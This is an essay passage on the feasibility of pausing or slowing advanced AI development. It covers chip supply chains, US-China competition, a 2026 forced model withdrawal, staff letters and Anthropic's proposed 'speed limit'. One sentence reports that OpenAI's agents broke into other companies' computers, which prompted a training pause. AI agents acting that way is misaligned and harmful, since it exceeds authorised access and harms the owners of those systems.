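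AI developers all depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, although Google also trains models on its own. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of both companies' most advanced chips. To do so, it needs machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips too, but they can't buy ASML's best machines, so they have struggled to match the quality and quantity of TSMC's.

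This concentration gives governments a means of controlling large training runs that they never had for gene editing, for example. It also means that the effect of stopping would differ between the United States and China. Suppose, hypothetically, that five American companies each have a 20% chance per year of building advanced AI and three Chinese companies each have a 10% chance. If the Chinese companies stopped, the average wait would grow by about two months. If the American companies stopped, it would grow by about two years and five months. If the Chinese companies' chances then halved because they had nobody to follow, it would grow by nearly six years in total.

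One country's exit might also change what the other wants. Soviet physicists were already studying the hydrogen bomb by 1948, but Stalin ordered them to build one only after Truman announced in 1950 that the United States would develop its own. This suggests that a government may do less when its rival does less. However, the Soviet Union kept a huge biological weapons programme after the United States had closed its own. Chinese leaders could react either way if the United States stopped developing advanced AI.

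The two countries have at least begun to talk. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of an agreement to slow AI development, but governments would need something like it for such an agreement to work.

### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

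Anthropic's rivals had 19 days to win over its customers. However, OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order on testing new models disclaims any licensing requirement.

This small test of state power showed that a government can stop a release within days if the company is on its territory and keeps the model on its own computers. The test is much weaker evidence about stopping development. The order applied to finished models, so Anthropic and its rivals could go on training new ones, and 19 days is much shorter than the usual gap between the leading companies. American officials also had no such power over Chinese developers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and no government can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded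 it.

### How AI compares with technologies that people held back

The civilian technologies and weapons that people held back had several features in common, though no case had all of them. Advanced AI has some of these features and lacks others:

| Feature that helped restraint | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few people had built careers on the technology | No |
| The work made no money until it was finished | No, because today's models already sell |
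| One institution controlled the work | No |
| The first user would gain little | Probably not |
| Builders needed large, visible facilities | Yes, but outsiders can't see what runs inside them |
| Builders depended on a few suppliers | Yes, for the best chips |
| The public was hostile | Increasingly |
| Partial restraint removed part of the risk | Perhaps not |

In a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas thought that countries and companies had found it easier to give up a technology on their own when it needed a long development programme with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. Nuclear-powered aircraft are an example, because an unfinished one could not be sold. An AI company can sell each model it makes on the way to advanced AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic has made a profit in two consecutive quarters. An executive who wanted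 to stop would have to give up that kind of existing income as well as any future business.

Maas also thought that people had no strong aversion to AI, or less than they had to earlier technologies. That was fair in 2022 but is less so now. In the November 2026 elections, candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). Opposition to data centres is partly about electricity bills and noise, though, so it may not become opposition to advanced AI itself.

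Korzekwa's essay for AI Impacts raises two problems with a ban on AI that monitoring chips and buildings wouldn't solve. First, a nuclear power station is easy to recognise, but a data centre training an AI model can look much like one updating a search engine, so inspectors would need access to the computers or the staff as well as satellite pictures. Second, someone who worries about nuclear waste can think that ten power stations are about half as bad as twenty. But if a single AI system could do catastrophic harm, a ban that stopped nine companies out of ten might achieve very little.

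Regulators are not yet as cautious about AI as the officials who approve medical trials are about challenge trials, but they could be, and that would help. Korzekwa sees no particular reason why people would assign blame differently with AI, but he isn't sure AI regulators would face the same incentives. They probably would if a law required a named agency to approve each large training run.

AI is harder to stop than cloning or geoengineering, mainly because developers can earn so much from it before it is finished. It is easier to police than gene editing as long as the best models need enormous numbers of advanced chips. Training methods that need fewer chips would make it harder to police every year.

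### Carrying on, changing direction or slowing down

Barnett and colleagues argue that a developer who stops only hands the work to others. The model supports this when the developer is one of ten equal and independent teams. But they also want automation to come sooner, because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. If a start-up can bring automation forward by hiring more engineers, a large company can delay it by stopping, which contradicts their claim that stopping only hands the work to others.

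The journalist Garrison Lovely goes further in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) and asks why anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable would bother to persuade people of it. Drago makes a similar point about recruiting. This objection is weaker, because someone who is certain that AGI will be built can still want to hire people to build it sooner.

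Lovely himself thinks AGI is a choice. He grants that people may build it eventually if humanity lasts for many millennia, but he thinks it matters a great deal whether that takes five, 20 or 100 years. He argues that the date depends on people's decisions, because the computing power to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, had existed for more than a decade. A rough calculation supports this. Training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, and the fastest supercomputer at the start of 2009 could do about 10¹⁵ a second, so it would have needed a little over three weeks at full speed. But the delay came from missing ideas as well as a lack of interest, since nobody had the transformer design in 2009 and an earlier design would have needed more computing to do as well.

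He also gives an example of scientists who stopped together. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work continue. The pause lasted about seven months and did not stop the technology, but it changed how people used it. Their approach is closer to what most AI companies now propose than a permanent ban is. However, the biologists had an easier task because hardly anyone was making money from the work yet.

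Lovely wants governments to order cloud-computing providers to halt large training runs that break safety rules. The rules could apply only to developers able to spend more than $100 million on one run, which would exempt small companies and most researchers. He thinks this is easier than cutting carbon emissions, because 82% of the world's energy production comes from fossil fuels and nobody yet depends on AGI. He is right about dependence, but a country that stops developing AGI may fear that a rival will build it and use it to dominate them, while countries that burn less coal rarely have that fear.

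Drago is less interested in stopping AI development than in redirecting it, so that developers build AI that helps people do their jobs before others build AI that replaces them. He thinks this is possible partly because talented researchers are so scarce. Meta reportedly offered one of them $1 billion, was turned down, and had to add about $500 million. Researchers who are that hard to replace can affect what gets built by refusing to work on it. Drago also expects a large market for tools that keep workers competitive, but warns that it will shrink if workers lose their wages to automation first. If he is right, which kind of AI is built first could have lasting effects.

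Drago's historical example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for decades before it could compete with coal. It now supplies about a third of the world's electricity (he says close to half, which is nearer its share of generating capacity). The example supports his claim that people can bring a better technology forward, but it doesn't show that the better technology will replace the worse one in time, because fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. His argument about talent may also weaken soon. By September 2026 Amodei thought that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was the main reason for its faster progress, and AI systems that do research can't refuse to work for a lab as human researchers can.

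### Slowing down together

Many people inside the AI companies want to slow down but don't want to do it alone. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of their employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The letter describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but does not ask for an immediate one.

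In one count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. He noticed that SpaceX was missing. The signers were a small minority at each of the three companies, but they included many senior researchers.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position using a standard idea from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, but all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Promises aren't enough, because each company gains by breaking its own. If instead each company would gladly slow down once it was sure that the others had, reliable inspection might be enough. The companies' public statements fit both descriptions. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower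 pace within nine hours, but they gave up nothing at the time by doing so.

Some of their actions did delay their own training. Altman said that OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into other companies' computers in July, and OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race. So the companies can slow down on their own, but so far they have done so only by weeks.

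Amodei's November plan would use the law to reduce what any one company loses by slowing down. Outside testers would examine the most advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do. A government agency could block a training run as well as a release. It would base limits on what a model can do and how well its developer has secured it, rather than cap developers' computing power. Parekh thinks this is close to a licence to train, and that few people noticed how far-reaching it is.

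The plan also includes a waiting period before a company can use a new model to help build its successors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic has adopted only 14, and attributes the difference to competitive pressure. The wait limits how many times a year a new model can help build the next one, to about four with a 90-day wait, six with 60 days and 26 with 14 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore make little difference unless an AI could build its own successor within a few weeks.

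Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states would take the lead, AI's benefits are too great to forgo, and people can build it safely. His company had sounded more open to one in June, when it called for a global agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications.

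People also disagree about who should set the pace. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the signatories urge the laboratories to negotiate a common pace themselves and let third parties verify it, since governments may be too slow. Amodei warns that some such agreements would be legally difficult without government help. Karpf objects to leaving the decision to the companies. He agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A common limit does tend to protect whoever is ahead, which is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set it, but not a reason to think it would fail.

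### Effects on whether, when, by whom and how safely

If one developer or one country stopped, it would probably have little effect on whether anyone ever builds advanced AI, because others would keep trying. The main exception is if the others lost interest without a leader to chase. An agreement among all the main developers could prevent advanced AI for as long as they kept to it and nobody outside could take their place.

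The effect on when advanced AI arrives ranges from almost no delay to a delay of several years. The delay is smallest if the one that stops is a company in the middle of a crowded field, and largest if it is the United States, whose companies lead and whose allies supply the chips.

Stopping most predictably changes who builds advanced AI. A company that stops gives up its own chance of being first, and if every American company stopped, China would very likely build it first. Amodei fears this effect most. It gives an American government a strong reason to prefer an agreement with China to stopping alone, even if stopping alone would delay advanced AI longer than any agreement the government could get.

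The effect on safety is the hardest to judge, because an exit can both remove a careful developer and give everyone else more time. Suppose a careful developer would run a 5% risk of catastrophe and nine others would each run a 20% risk. If all ten are equally likely to be first, the average risk is 18.5%, and the careful developer's exit raises it to 20%. Suppose also that each extra year of safety research lowers the risk by four percentage points. If the teams work independently, the exit delays advanced AI by about two weeks, which lowers the risk by less than 0.2 points, so the risk is still higher than before. If the others were following the careful developer, and the exit halves their chances of succeeding in any given month, the delay is about six months. That lowers the risk by about two points, to 18%, which is slightly below the original 18.5%.

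These numbers are invented, but developers who defend staying in the race rely on similar estimates. Amodei argues that Anthropic improves the whole industry by its example. He says that companies almost always become more interested in a safety practice after a candidate turns them down and cites it as a reason for joining Anthropic. He also concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the field. He has weighed these effects and decided that Anthropic should continue, but nobody has measured either of them, and he has an obvious interest in the answer.

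The value of extra time can change too. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models by studying the weak ones they had. He now believes that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk if developers use them to work on alignment. On his view, then, a delay could be very valuable even if advanced AI still gets built.
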